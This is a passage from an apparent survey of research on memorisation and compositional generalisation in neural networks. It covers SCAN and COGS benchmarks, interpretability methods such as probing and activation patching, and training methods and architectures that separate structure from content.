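Memorising a rare item can also help a model answer questions about new combinations. Suppose a model adds up the values of the features in each input and has already learned the values of the common ones. If an input has the answer 11 and contains one rare feature alongside common features worth 7 in total, the rare feature must be worth 4. If the model learns from another input that a different rare feature is worth 6, it can predict that the two rare features add up to 10 without having seen them together.

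In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2026) proved two results about linear models that fit their training data with the smallest possible weights. They assumed that each input has only a few features and that rare features seldom occur together. If the training answers have no errors, the model learns the exact values of most of the rare features it has seen, even those seen only once. If the answers contain random errors with variance σ², combining t rare features adds an error of roughly σ²t.

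A linear model combines features correctly by design, so the proof doesn't explain how a network learns to combine them. The researchers therefore also trained image networks to add three numbers, each represented by a picture. Most of the pictures were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters, each with its own value and each shown in only one training example. Each test example contained two of these characters. The table gives the test loss, where lower is better.

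| How the network combines the pictures | No weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each separately, then adds the results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes each separately, then uses a learned linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes each separately, then uses a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes all three from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Without weight decay, all four networks fitted the training set almost perfectly, but only the first three could recombine what they had memorised. The fourth had probably stored something closer to whole sets of three pictures. Whether a network stored whole examples or reusable parts mattered far more here than whether it memorised at all.

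Weight decay made the first three networks much worse on the test, although their training loss rose only slightly. This suggests that they needed to memorise the rare characters, but strong weight decay may also have affected other things the networks had learned. Zhou, Ma and Ge point out that memorising can hurt when a rare feature has the wrong label or happens to occur with a misleading one.

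### Whether memorising harms generalisation

These results show that memorising doesn't have to conflict with generalising. Classical learning theory treated them as opposites, because a model flexible enough to store arbitrary labels could give arbitrarily bad answers on new examples. But memorising does little harm if a stored item affects only inputs very similar to it, and it can even protect a rule. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives the example of a penguin, which a model can store as an exception instead of changing what it has learned about other birds.

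Stored items can still affect the wrong inputs. The same article describes language models that repeat the usual answer to a well-known brainteaser after someone has made the question much simpler. Lippl and Stachenfeld's "memorization leak" is a less visible example that occurs even when the training set contains no exceptions.

Small starting weights and strong weight decay worked well in a number task that four simple operations could explain. In the picture task, however, the network could learn the value of a rare character only by memorising the one example that contained it, which complicates the advice to use these settings.

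## Evidence from inside the network

Two networks can give the same answers on a test but compute them differently, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues' models did on familiar pairs of operations. If a network keeps structure and content separate, researchers should be able to find and read each in its internal state, and change one without changing the other. For instance, after a network reads "walk twice", replacing only its representation of "walk" with that of "jump" should change the output to JUMP JUMP.

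Internal similarities alone are weak evidence. As the SCAN training set gained verbs, the embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of other verbs, and Chang and colleagues' models gave equivalent fragments similar representations, but a network might not use such a similarity to produce its answers. Researchers therefore combine several methods:

- Probing means training a separate, usually simple, classifier to predict something from the network's internal state, such as which verb a command contains.
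- Ablation means switching off one component, often by replacing its output with an average, and measuring how the network's answers change.
- Activation swapping, or patching, means running the network on two inputs, copying part of the internal state from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

The attention heads and the residual stream are the parts of a transformer that matter for these experiments. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head weights the other positions in its own way. The residual stream is a list of numbers at each position, and every layer reads these numbers and adds to them.

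### Words and roles in a SCAN network

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, looked for separate parts in a network trained on SCAN. Their GRU scored 98.47% on the random split. Its encoder compresses a whole command into 100 numbers, and they tested whether those numbers are close to a sum with one term per word:

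encoding ≈ W Σₜ (fₜ ⊗ rₜ) + b.

Here fₜ is a list of numbers that depends only on the word, and rₜ is a list that depends only on the word's role in the command. ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, and W and b convert the sum to the right size.

A second network learned these lists and assigned the roles. When the decoder received the approximation instead of the real encoding, it still produced the correct actions for 94.83% of commands. Handwritten role schemes, such as numbering the words from left to right, reached 44% at most. Most of the learned roles represented a word's position within its clause. One was assigned only to "and", and another to the last word of a clause before "after", where "twice" or "thrice" can appear.

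The researchers then edited the encoding of "jump opposite left" directly, subtracting the term for "opposite" and adding the term for "around" in the same role. The output changed from LTURN LTURN JUMP to four repetitions of LTURN JUMP. Even a series of such replacements usually gave the predicted actions.

This is good evidence that the network represented words and roles separately, but on the random split it had already seen almost every clause in training. GRUs do badly on the jump split, so representing words and roles separately doesn't guarantee that a network can fit a new verb into that representation.

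### Homomorphism error

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, propose a single number for how well a network's representations follow the structure of its inputs. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves an operation, so combining two things and then mapping the result is the same as mapping each one and then combining them. If Φ(e) is the network's representation of a phrase e, the homomorphism error is the average of

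d(Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂)).

The symbol ∘ joins the two phrases, and d is a distance, in practice the mean squared difference. The researchers train the operation ⋆ to predict the representation of the whole phrase from the representations of its parts. They measure the error separately for modifiers ("jump twice") and for sequences ("look then walk").

One study trained small transformers on SCAN-style commands, in most cases with no more than two verbs, and tested them on commands with 5 to 12 verbs. One of its experiments inserted up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", into the training commands.

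| Training set or model | Modifier error | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningless words | About 0.002 | About 47% |
| 15 meaningless words | About 0.012 | About 42% |
| Commands with one verb | 0.015–0.018 | 35–47% |
| Commands with up to two, three or four verbs | 0.005–0.007 | 40–60% |
| One to ten layers | Little change | 40–60% |

The ranges cover different test lengths. Across the noise levels, a curve fitted to the modifier error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.73). But accuracy varied by only about five percentage points in total, and the sequence error hardly changed with noise.

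An and Du also used the modifier error as a training penalty:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × average modifier error in two of the layers,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They compared networks with the same seeds and noise levels, trained with and without it. The penalty lowered the modifier error (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁴) and raised out-of-distribution accuracy (p = 0.023, so chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time). It also lowered the sequence error, which it didn't target.

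The reason for the improvement is less clear because of how An and Du define the representation of a phrase. They represent "jump twice" as the average of the network's representations of "jump" and "twice". In the penalty, the operation ⋆ receives both of these, so it could compute their average exactly in any network, including one that had memorised every command. The penalty might instead help in a similar way to weight decay, by shrinking the representations, since smaller numbers give smaller squared differences. A more convincing version would compare "jump twice" with representations of "jump" and "twice" taken from other commands.

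### How a transformer learns to follow variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied how a mechanism for variable binding develops during training. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 17-line programs. Each of the first 16 lines sets a variable to a digit or to the value of an earlier variable, and the last line names the variable whose value the model must predict. If a program contains "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", the value of z is 8. Other lines form chains of assignments that don't affect the answer.

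Accuracy on new programs rose in two sudden jumps:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–800 | About 12% | Outputs a digit, but with no method for choosing it |
| 1,200–14,000 | 56% | Often outputs the digit from the first or second line |
| 34,000–105,400 | 99%, then over 99.9% | Follows the chain of variables |

The early shortcut worked fairly well because the programs were skewed towards long chains, which tend to start near the top. During the second phase, the network was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on the first line.

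To trace the later mechanism, the researchers changed the starting digit in a copy of each program, for example from "b = 8" to "b = 3". They then took the residual stream at one position and layer from the run on the altered program and inserted it into the run on the original. If the answer changed to 3, that part of the network was carrying the value. In programs where the shortcut would fail, the digit moved along the chain from line to line in the middle layers and reached the output position in the last layers. One attention head handled the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses an operation instead of storing a separate solution for each chain length.

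The network kept the shortcut for programs with the answer on the first line. An early layer still sent the digit straight to the end, and swapping the state there changed the answer more than 80% of the time. The network follows the chain only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. This differs from Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, in which a general circuit takes over from a memorising one. The test score above 99.9% therefore came from a mixture of two methods.

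Wu and colleagues then looked for separate representations of names and values. At the input to the seventh layer (the paper's layer 6), 10 directions in the residual stream were enough to predict the digit, and 26 were enough to predict the variable's name. Swapping only the digit directions had the predicted effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did in 87.08%. These swaps come close to the ideal test, which changes one part and leaves the other alone. However, the test programs came from the same generator as the training programs and had chains of at most four steps. In the four-step programs, the researchers could trace the digit only partway along the chain.

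### Matching positions to apply a new function

Variable names and digits are both content, in a sense. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, studied a task closer to SCAN, in which a network has to work out a structure from one example and fill it with other content. A typical prompt might contain:

- the colours A = red, B = blue and D = pink
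- an example of a function, A S D = pink red
- the question B S A

The function S swaps its two arguments, so the answer is "red blue". The symbols and functions change from prompt to prompt. A transformer with two encoder layers and two decoder layers answered 98% of new prompts correctly. The researchers worked backwards from its output to find the attention heads responsible.

1. Some heads compare the two sides of the example. "Pink" comes first in the output, and it belongs to D, the third symbol on the left. The first output should therefore come from the third position.
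2. Other heads label each colour with its symbol's position in the question. A is third in "B S A", so "red" gets the label "third".
3. An output head matches the two positions and copies the colour, giving "red". The same process then gives "blue".

The first step represents the structure as a list of positions, without colours, and the second attaches content to those positions. When the researchers swapped the position information for A and B and changed nothing else, the output head's attention moved from "red" to "blue". The researchers couldn't fully control the network's final output this way, because several heads do similar jobs.

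### Abstract patterns in Llama 3

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for something similar in Llama 3 70B, a pretrained language model. Each prompt had two complete examples of a pattern and one incomplete example, all made of randomly chosen tokens (words or parts of words). With the pattern A-B-A, a prompt could be "cat pen cat, sun leg sun, map box", and the correct continuation is "map". The model was right 95% of the time. The researchers propose that it reaches the answer in three stages:

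1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads at the second "cat" attend to the first one, because the two tokens match. They mostly copy where the match is, and little about the word itself. This marks the third item as another A.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third items of the earlier examples. They predict that the next item is also an A.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads attend to "map", which has the role of A in the last example, and copy it to the output.

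The main causal test used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different patterns:

| Prompt | Pattern | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| cat pen cat, sun leg sun, map box | A-B-A | map |
| pen cat cat, leg sun sun, box map | A-B-B | map |

If a head's output represents the word "map", copying it from the second run into the first should change nothing. If it represents the variable, copying it gives the first run the instruction to repeat the second item, so the model should move towards "box", which isn't the correct answer to either prompt. Copying outputs in the early and middle layers had this effect, at the positions the three-stage account predicts. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the pattern the same and reversed the last pair of words.

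Ablation gave consistent results. Switching off the heads in order of effect, strongest first, quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When the researchers instead switched off the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same reduction.

The symbolic induction heads are also mostly different from ordinary induction heads, which continue literal repetitions. After A B C A B, for example, an ordinary induction head helps the model predict C (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Across Llama's heads, scores for the two roles correlated at only 0.13.

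Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the variables aren't perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two kinds of head were similar mainly when the role was the same, but they still contained some information about the particular token. The swapping and ablation experiments each used only 20 prompts, and the swaps used only prompts that the model had answered correctly.

### The same task in networks trained from scratch

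Li and Webb (2026) reproduced only part of this mechanism in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, a follow-up that shares an author with the Llama study. They trained transformers with the GPT-2 design on A-B-A and A-B-B patterns, with one complete example per prompt. They again found symbol abstraction heads, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the network first stored the last two words in separate directions according to their roles. Later layers then rotated these directions, depending on the pattern, so that the output layer would read the correct word.

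Results from probes trained on one pattern and tested on the other fit this description. The probes perfectly identified a word's role in the first five layers and the correct answer, whatever its role, in the last five.

The researchers then measured how easily they could change the rule without changing any words. They averaged the internal state at the third word for each pattern and added the difference between the two averages to the state for a new prompt. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gave the other pattern's answer.

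| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | Near 0% |
| 100,000 examples or more | 100% |
| 50 different words | 0% |
| 100 different words, two patterns | 5% |
| 100 different words, ten patterns | 95% |
| 500 different words or more | Close to 100% |
| Any word can be A or B | 98% |
| Each word is always A or always B | Near 0% |

The flip rate adds little for the networks trained on 200 examples, because they also failed the ordinary test. It is more useful in the last row, where the networks scored almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. They could do this without comparing any words, because the third word alone was enough to identify the pattern. When the researchers reversed the words' roles, networks with a small vocabulary failed, while those with a large vocabulary still succeeded.

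With 50 or 100 words and two patterns, the flip rate was low when accuracy first reached 95%, then rose sharply after much more training. An ordinary accuracy curve would not have shown this change. A much smaller network trained on 50 words had a flip rate of 96% as soon as its accuracy levelled off, compared with 0% for the standard network. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. Their explanation resembles the argument that networks learn rules when memorising takes too much storage.

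Even without attention heads, a plain network that received all the words at once also reached a flip rate of 100% with a large vocabulary, although the researchers don't know how it works inside. A low flip rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because the method assumes that adding the same list of numbers changes the rule in every prompt. A network that represented the rule in a more complicated way could also score near zero.

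### Information that a network doesn't use

A successful probe shows only that the network contains the information. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave the language model Pythia-1.4B lists of six names, each paired with a task, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. The fully trained model answered 272 of 400 questions wrongly. A probe identified the correct task in 225 of those 272 cases, whereas guessing among the six would have been right about 45 times.

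A model can answer incorrectly even when the information needed for the correct answer reaches its output. Ravulapalli and Chadha show this with an imaginary model that picks the higher-scoring of two options. The first option always scores 0. The second scores −1 when it is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model therefore always picks the first option, even though the second option's score reveals the correct answer every time. In a separate test on Pythia's errors at the end of training, they found no reliable difference between what they could decode from the final internal state and from the scores for the possible answers.

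*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the state that represented the objects, but swapping those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count. A failed probe therefore does not prove that a network lacks a representation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke internal states into simpler features and found that removing features important to both the probe and the model changed the output much more than removing those important only to the probe.

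### More than one explanation of the same network

Swapping and ablation have a different weakness, which is that several explanations can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit (a subset of the network's neurons and connections). In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computed XOR, many circuits reproduced the answers perfectly. A single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and two different algorithms perfectly matched the network's behaviour under swapping.

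The difficulty also arises in larger networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that search methods can find circuits with different structures that carry out the same computation. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components, such as whole layers' processing blocks, are consistent across examples of a task but overlap heavily with the circuits for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example. So finding a circuit that applies a rule shows that the network contains a working implementation of the rule, but not that it is the only one or that the network uses it for every input.

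Short prompts can also make a mechanism look simpler than it is. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine language models with 2 to 72 billion weights on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by a question such as "Who loves pie?" Earlier work on two or three pairs had suggested that models find the position of the right pair and retrieve the name from there. That mechanism fits the idea of a structure with interchangeable content, because the position doesn't depend on the words.

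When a list contained 20 groups of words, position explained the models' answers well only near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of one model's behaviour in the swapping tests. The models also used the words themselves, either by finding the group that contained the word in the question or by following a pointer to the answer word. A description combining all three methods had 95% agreement with the models' predicted probabilities.

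## Training methods and architectures that separate structure from content

Examining a trained network can show what it computes, but not why it learned to do so. Changing the training method or architecture tests this more directly. If a change makes whole examples harder to memorise and the network then handles held-out combinations, memorisation was probably part of the original problem. But most such changes also give the network extra information, such as which words are interchangeable, and that alone could explain the improvement.

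### Penalising repeated answers

On the jump split, a standard transformer answered about 80% of test commands with an output from the training set. Jiang and colleagues designed mutual exclusivity training to discourage this. For each training pair (x, y), a program creates an altered input x̃, which is similar to x but should have a different output. The network then trains on the sum of two losses:

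−log p(y | x) − log(1 − p(y | x̃)).

The first term is the usual loss. The second, called an unlikelihood loss, penalises the network for giving the altered input the same output. This penalty is about 2.3 when p(y | x̃) is 0.9 and about 0.1 when p(y | x̃) is 0.1.

The program alters an input by replacing one randomly chosen word with another of the same grammatical type. "Walk left twice" might become "run left twice", for which the original output, LTURN WALK LTURN WALK, is wrong. This method requires a list of which words share a type, but not the correct output for the altered command. For COGS, a standard part-of-speech tagger supplies the types. For SCAN, the researchers grouped words that occur in the same immediate contexts.

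The penalty is occasionally mistaken on SCAN, since replacing "and" with "after" in "walk and walk" leaves the correct output unchanged.

The penalty applies to the probability of the whole output, so the network can satisfy it by making only the wrong symbols unlikely. An alternative version averaged the penalty over every symbol, including those still right for the altered command. This version reduced accuracy on COGS from 76% to 6%.

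Jiang and colleagues also tried a meta-learning variant, which targets how the network learns. With the two losses L₁ and L₂, weights θ and step size α, the procedure first takes a trial step, θ′ = θ − α∇L₁(θ). It then adjusts the original weights to reduce L₁(θ) + L₂(θ′). This favours weights from which the network can learn the answer to one command without making that answer more likely for a similar command.

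The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Test | Network | Standard training | Mutual exclusivity training | Meta-learning variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | Transformer | 76.1 ± 2.3% | 80.6 ± 1.1% | 78.1 ± 1.8% |
| Compound divergence, split 1 | LSTM | 21.5 ± 3.3% | 33.2 ± 1.2% | 31.3 ± 2.2% |
| Compound divergence, split 2 | LSTM | 13.5 ± 3.5% | 38.7 ± 2.3% | 36.2 ± 2.8% |
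| Compound divergence, split 3 | LSTM | 13.1 ± 2.1% | 14.8 ± 1.8% | 15.6 ± 2.3% |
| Around-right | Transformer | 19.9 ± 10.4% | 32.4 ± 17.8% | 36.6 ± 7.2% |
| Jump | Transformer | 3.5 ± 1.7% | 1.9 ± 1.8% | 1.8 ± 1.5% |

The gains from the main method on COGS and the first two compound divergence splits are clearly larger than the variation between runs. The method improved results on the second split even though adding invented words (prim2primX) didn't help the LSTM, so the tendency to repeat old answers seems to have been part of the problem on that split.

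Some other differences are too small to interpret given the variation between runs. The main method gained less than one standard deviation on the third split, and its average gain of 12.5 points on around-right is smaller than the 17.8-point spread between its runs. The same is true of the combination with prim2primX, where the meta-learning variant raised the average jump score from 64% to 74%, but with standard deviations of 15 and 21 points.

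Neither version helped on jump without invented words. A network can learn that WALK WALK is the wrong answer to "jump twice" without learning that JUMP JUMP is right, and it can avoid repeating an old output by producing a new wrong one. Jiang and colleagues observe that the method fails when the original network is extremely weak. In a simpler task, some words occurred only alone in training, and the test put them before another word. The standard transformer already scored 63% on this task, and both versions of the method raised the score to 100%.

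### Separate vectors for content and role

Li and colleagues changed the network itself. They gave each word two embeddings: a content vector, which determines the action, and a role vector, which helps determine the order of the actions. For "jump twice after look", the network works as follows:

1. An LSTM encoder–decoder reads only the role vectors. At each output step, it chooses a position in the command instead of an action.
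2. It should choose the position of "look" once and then that of "jump" twice.
3. The network retrieves the content vector at each chosen position, and a single layer converts it into an action. The result is LOOK JUMP JUMP.

In practice, the model makes this choice with attention weights aₜᵢ, so the vector it retrieves at step t is Σᵢ aₜᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the content vector of word i. The decoder also doesn't receive its previous output, because that output would reveal which actions the command contains.

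Using two vectors doesn't guarantee a separation, because the network could still learn to store a word's identity in its role vector. Li and colleagues therefore add random noise to both vectors during training and penalise large values. The penalty discourages the network from making its vectors so large that the noise has little effect. Training therefore favours keeping only the distinctions that improve the network's predictions.

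This design scored 98.8% on jump. The researchers then removed parts of it:

| Version | Jump accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full design | 98.8 ± 1.4% |
| No noise or penalty on content vectors | 79.8 ± 11.3% |
| Decoder receives its previous output | 68.8 ± 15.0% |
| One vector per word | 63.4 ± 36.3% |
| No noise or penalty on role vectors | 29.5 ± 36.3% |
| No noise or penalty on either | 14.1 ± 23.2% |

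With two vectors but no limit on what they store, the network did about as well as the best earlier model, which had scored 14.0%. The limit on role vectors mattered most. This supports the idea that standard networks fail partly because a word's identity influences how they handle structure. The large standard deviations show that the weakened versions learned a working solution only some of the time.

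SCAN suits this design because most of its words supply either an action or a structure. Li and colleagues therefore created a task in which adjectives affect both the output words and their order. The network has to rearrange "push blue metal small cube" as PUSH CUBE SMALL BLUE METAL, so it needs to know both which colour "blue" is and that colours come after sizes. In training, "rubber" appears only with the same few words. The two-vector network answered every test command correctly, while a standard LSTM got 2.1% right.

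They also tried a small English–French test with the invented word "daxy". The network matched five of the eight reference translations, compared with one for an earlier model. Its other three translations were also correct and differed only in using "tu" or "vous" for "you". Eight sentences are too few to show that the design is useful for translation in general.

Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, proposed a similar design called syntactic attention. One stream estimates which output word each input word produces, using that input word alone. The other uses the whole input to determine which input word matters at each step. The model averaged 78.4% accuracy on the jump test, with a standard deviation of 27.4 points, which suggests that separating the two kinds of information can help a great deal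 but does not do so reliably.

### Why compression can favour the right rule

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, explains why the two-vector design works on jump. The explanation depends on how much information the role vectors can carry. For a signal of average power P with added noise of variance N, the limit is

½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per number.

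Penalising large vectors reduces P, and with it the number of distinctions the network can afford to make.

The word "jump" never appears in a longer command during training, so giving it its own role vector would use more information without improving any prediction. The solution that uses the least information gives "jump", "walk", "run" and "look" the same role vector. The part of the network that handles structure then receives the same input for "jump twice" as for "walk twice", so it selects the same position in both. In "jump twice", that position holds the content vector for "jump", which the network has already learned to convert into JUMP.

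Li proves this partly by computer search. SCAN's 13 words need only four different role vectors:

- "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left", "right" and "around"
- "turn", "twice" and "opposite"
- "and" and "thrice"
- "after"

These groups don't match ordinary grammar, but the sequence of role vectors still identifies the structure of every command. The search found no equally good assignment that fits the training data and gives the four verbs different role vectors. The proof assumes that training reaches the best solution and that attention selects one word at a time, which real training only approximates.

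Li also states a general theorem, which he checked with the proof assistant Lean. A model is guaranteed to generalise compositionally if and only if it meets three conditions:

- It combines its parts in the same arrangement as some correct way of solving the task.
- Each intermediate result keeps apart the cases that the next step needs to distinguish.
- It doesn't keep apart any other cases.

A small experiment illustrates the last condition. The task is to say whether an odd number of three bits are 1, after training on six of the eight possible combinations. Li built a network that combines the first two bits and then combines the result with the third. With noise and a penalty on large values, it answered both held-out combinations correctly in all 25 runs. Without them, it answered both wrongly in every run, although it was perfect on the training set. An architecture that matched the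 structure of the task was therefore not enough to prevent memorisation.

### Changing what the words mean

Another approach is to change what words mean during training, so that memorised answers are wrong. Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, trained a network on thousands of small problems, called episodes. The meanings of SCAN's four verbs changed between episodes, so "jump" might mean WALK in one and LOOK in the next, while words such as "twice" kept their usual meanings. In each episode, the network received 20 commands with their outputs and had to answer 20 others.

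There are 24 ways to assign the four actions to the four verbs, and Lake left out the true one. Each answer to "jump twice" is correct in five or six of the remaining 23, so a table that stored a single answer would be right about a quarter of the time. The network does better if it stores the meaning of "twice" in its weights and gets the verbs' meanings from the current examples.

Lake's network keeps these examples in an external memory, which pairs an encoding of each command with an encoding of its output. For each word of a new command, attention compares the network's current state with the stored commands and retrieves a weighted mixture of their outputs. At test time, the memory held only the four verbs with their true meanings, and the weights stayed fixed. The network scored 99.95% on jump, while the same network with ordinary training and no memory scored 0.03%.

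This test is easier than the original jump split. In five of the 23 training assignments, "jump" meant JUMP, so the network had practised some of the correct answers. Lake's second experiment removed this advantage by never pairing "jump" with JUMP during training. It also added 20 verbs and 20 actions. The network still scored 98.71%. Ordinary training with the same extra verbs reached only 12.26%, so the extra verbs alone don't explain the result.

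Even in this experiment, training had included many longer commands in which "jump" had other meanings, so the network had learned how the word could be used. The result therefore shows that a network can give a familiar word a new meaning and use it compositionally, but not that it can handle an entirely new word. Lake acknowledges that the method requires every input and output symbol to have appeared in training.

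The same method can teach mutual exclusivity, which ordinary training failed to produce in Gandhi and Lake's experiments. Each episode had four made-up words and four colours, but gave the meanings of only three words. The network learned to infer the fourth word's meaning, and answered every test question correctly when the words were paired with colours in new ways.

### Comparing networks with people

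In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) applied the idea to a standard transformer without an external memory. Each input contained examples followed by a new instruction, and the rules as well as the word meanings changed between episodes.

The study compared the transformer with 25 people who learned a small artificial language. Participants studied 14 instructions, each paired with a row of coloured circles, and then responded to ten new instructions. One word, like "jump" in SCAN, appeared only by itself in the examples.

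| Measure | People | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the output was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turned every word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors on one function that kept the input order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The transformer's scores here come from sampling its answers according to their probabilities. When it always gave its most probable answer, it made no mistakes.

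The similarity between the transformer's errors and people's is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Lake and Baroni deliberately included such errors in the training episodes, at about the rate people made them. A transformer trained only on correct answers predicted people's responses less well. A hand-written model that combined the true rules with the same biases did about as well as the transformer trained with errors. A standard network can therefore reproduce this mixture of rules and biases, but the comparison doesn't show that people acquire it in the same way.

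Meta-learning also brought error rates below 1% on tests of lexical generalisation in SCAN and COGS. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* reports that a meta-trained network also resembled people in handling new combinations of colours and animals, and in doing better when related examples were grouped than when they were mixed.

### Giving the network the rules

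Longer commands remained difficult for these methods. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025) solved SCAN's length split with a system called MIRAGE, but they gave it much more information. Its transformer trains on randomly generated grammars, not SCAN examples. To answer SCAN commands, it receives a complete list of the rules, including how many phrases go before and after each function word and which rules to apply first.

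In MIRAGE, a transformer identifies the parts of a command that it can process next. A separate program replaces each part with a single placeholder, and the transformer then reads the shortened command. Because each pass handles only one level of structure, a model trained on commands with two levels can process much deeper ones. MIRAGE scored over 99% on every split tested, including jump and length.

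These scores depend on accurate rules. Shifting the number of phrases before or after each function word by one or two reduced accuracy to 0.065%, and removing the order of priority reduced it to 72%. The researchers also provide two programs that extract rules from examples, so a person doesn't have to write them by hand. The result shows that a transformer can apply rules found by another system, but provides little evidence about whether it would find them itself.

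An ordinary transformer trained on SCAN with the same list of rules in its input scored 0.03% on jump and 16% on length. So having the rules didn't help unless training required the network to use them.

### Rewarding complete answers

The standard loss, which all the methods so far use at some point, rewards the network for predicting each output symbol. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) instead reward a model for its complete answer. They used two pretrained language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. After some initial standard training, each model generated eight answers to every training question. In the simplest version, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0.

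The training method compares each reward r with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation.

If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and don't favour any of them.

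The researchers also tried a reward that gives partial credit for content and structure separately. For "jump twice and turn left", the correct output is JUMP JUMP LTURN. The answer WALK WALK LTURN has the right structure but only one of the two required actions. JUMP LTURN LTURN has both actions, but its pattern is right in only two of the three positions.

| Test | Model | Standard training | Reward for exact answers | Reward with partial credit |
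|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN length | Llama | 11.9% | 18.5% | 23.4% |
| SCAN length | Qwen | 18.4% | 22.7% | 21.8% |
| SCAN "turn left" | Llama | 69.0% | 71.5% | 70.7% |
| COGS | Llama | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.9% |
| CFQ, average of three splits | Llama | 81.1% | 83.1% | 83.9% |

Both rewards improved every score, but usually by only a few points. Partial credit helped Llama considerably on the SCAN length split but didn't help Qwen, so it's unclear whether scoring content and structure separately helps. On this split, Llama's answers included 98% of the required actions on average and matched 92% of the pattern, but fewer than a quarter were completely correct.

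Fu and Liu also measured how often the models' wrong answers copied common fragments from the training set. They looked at sequences of three symbols in CFQ and GeoQuery, leaving out any that also belonged in the correct answer. After reinforcement learning, the fragments in wrong answers were less common in the training data, which suggests that the models relied less on familiar patterns. However, the models didn't get exactly the same questions wrong, so some of the difference could come from the questions themselves.

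The table shows the share of SCAN length commands that Llama answered correctly at least once in repeated attempts, which helps explain what changed.

| Training | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.0% | 20.7% | 23.8% |
| Reward for exact answers | 18.6% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| Reward with partial credit | 23.9% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

Reinforcement learning doubled the score for a single attempt but barely changed the score for ten attempts. The model could already produce most of these correct answers, and reinforcement learning made it produce them more often. This fits the exact-answer reward, which can strengthen a correct answer only if the model generates one. The single-attempt score after standard training had therefore understated the model's ability to generalise. However, for about three quarters of the commands, the model did not produce the correct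 answer in ten attempts after either kind of training.

### Whether these methods build in the answer

A common objection is that these methods succeed because their designers already know how the test works. Each one supplies different information about SCAN:

| Method | Information supplied | Jump | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusivity training, transformer | Which words are of the same type | 1.9% | Not tested |
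| Syntactic attention | Separate streams for content and order | 78.4% | 15.2% |
| Two vectors per word | Separate vectors, with limits on what they store | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Lake's meta-learning | Which words can exchange meanings | 99.95% | 16.6% |
| MIRAGE | The complete rules and their order | 99.7% | 99.4% |

The two separate-channel designs and Lake's method are built on the assumption that content is interchangeable, which is what the jump split tests. That assumption doesn't help much with longer commands, and all three still do poorly on those. Only MIRAGE, which receives the complete rules, does well on both the jump split and longer commands.

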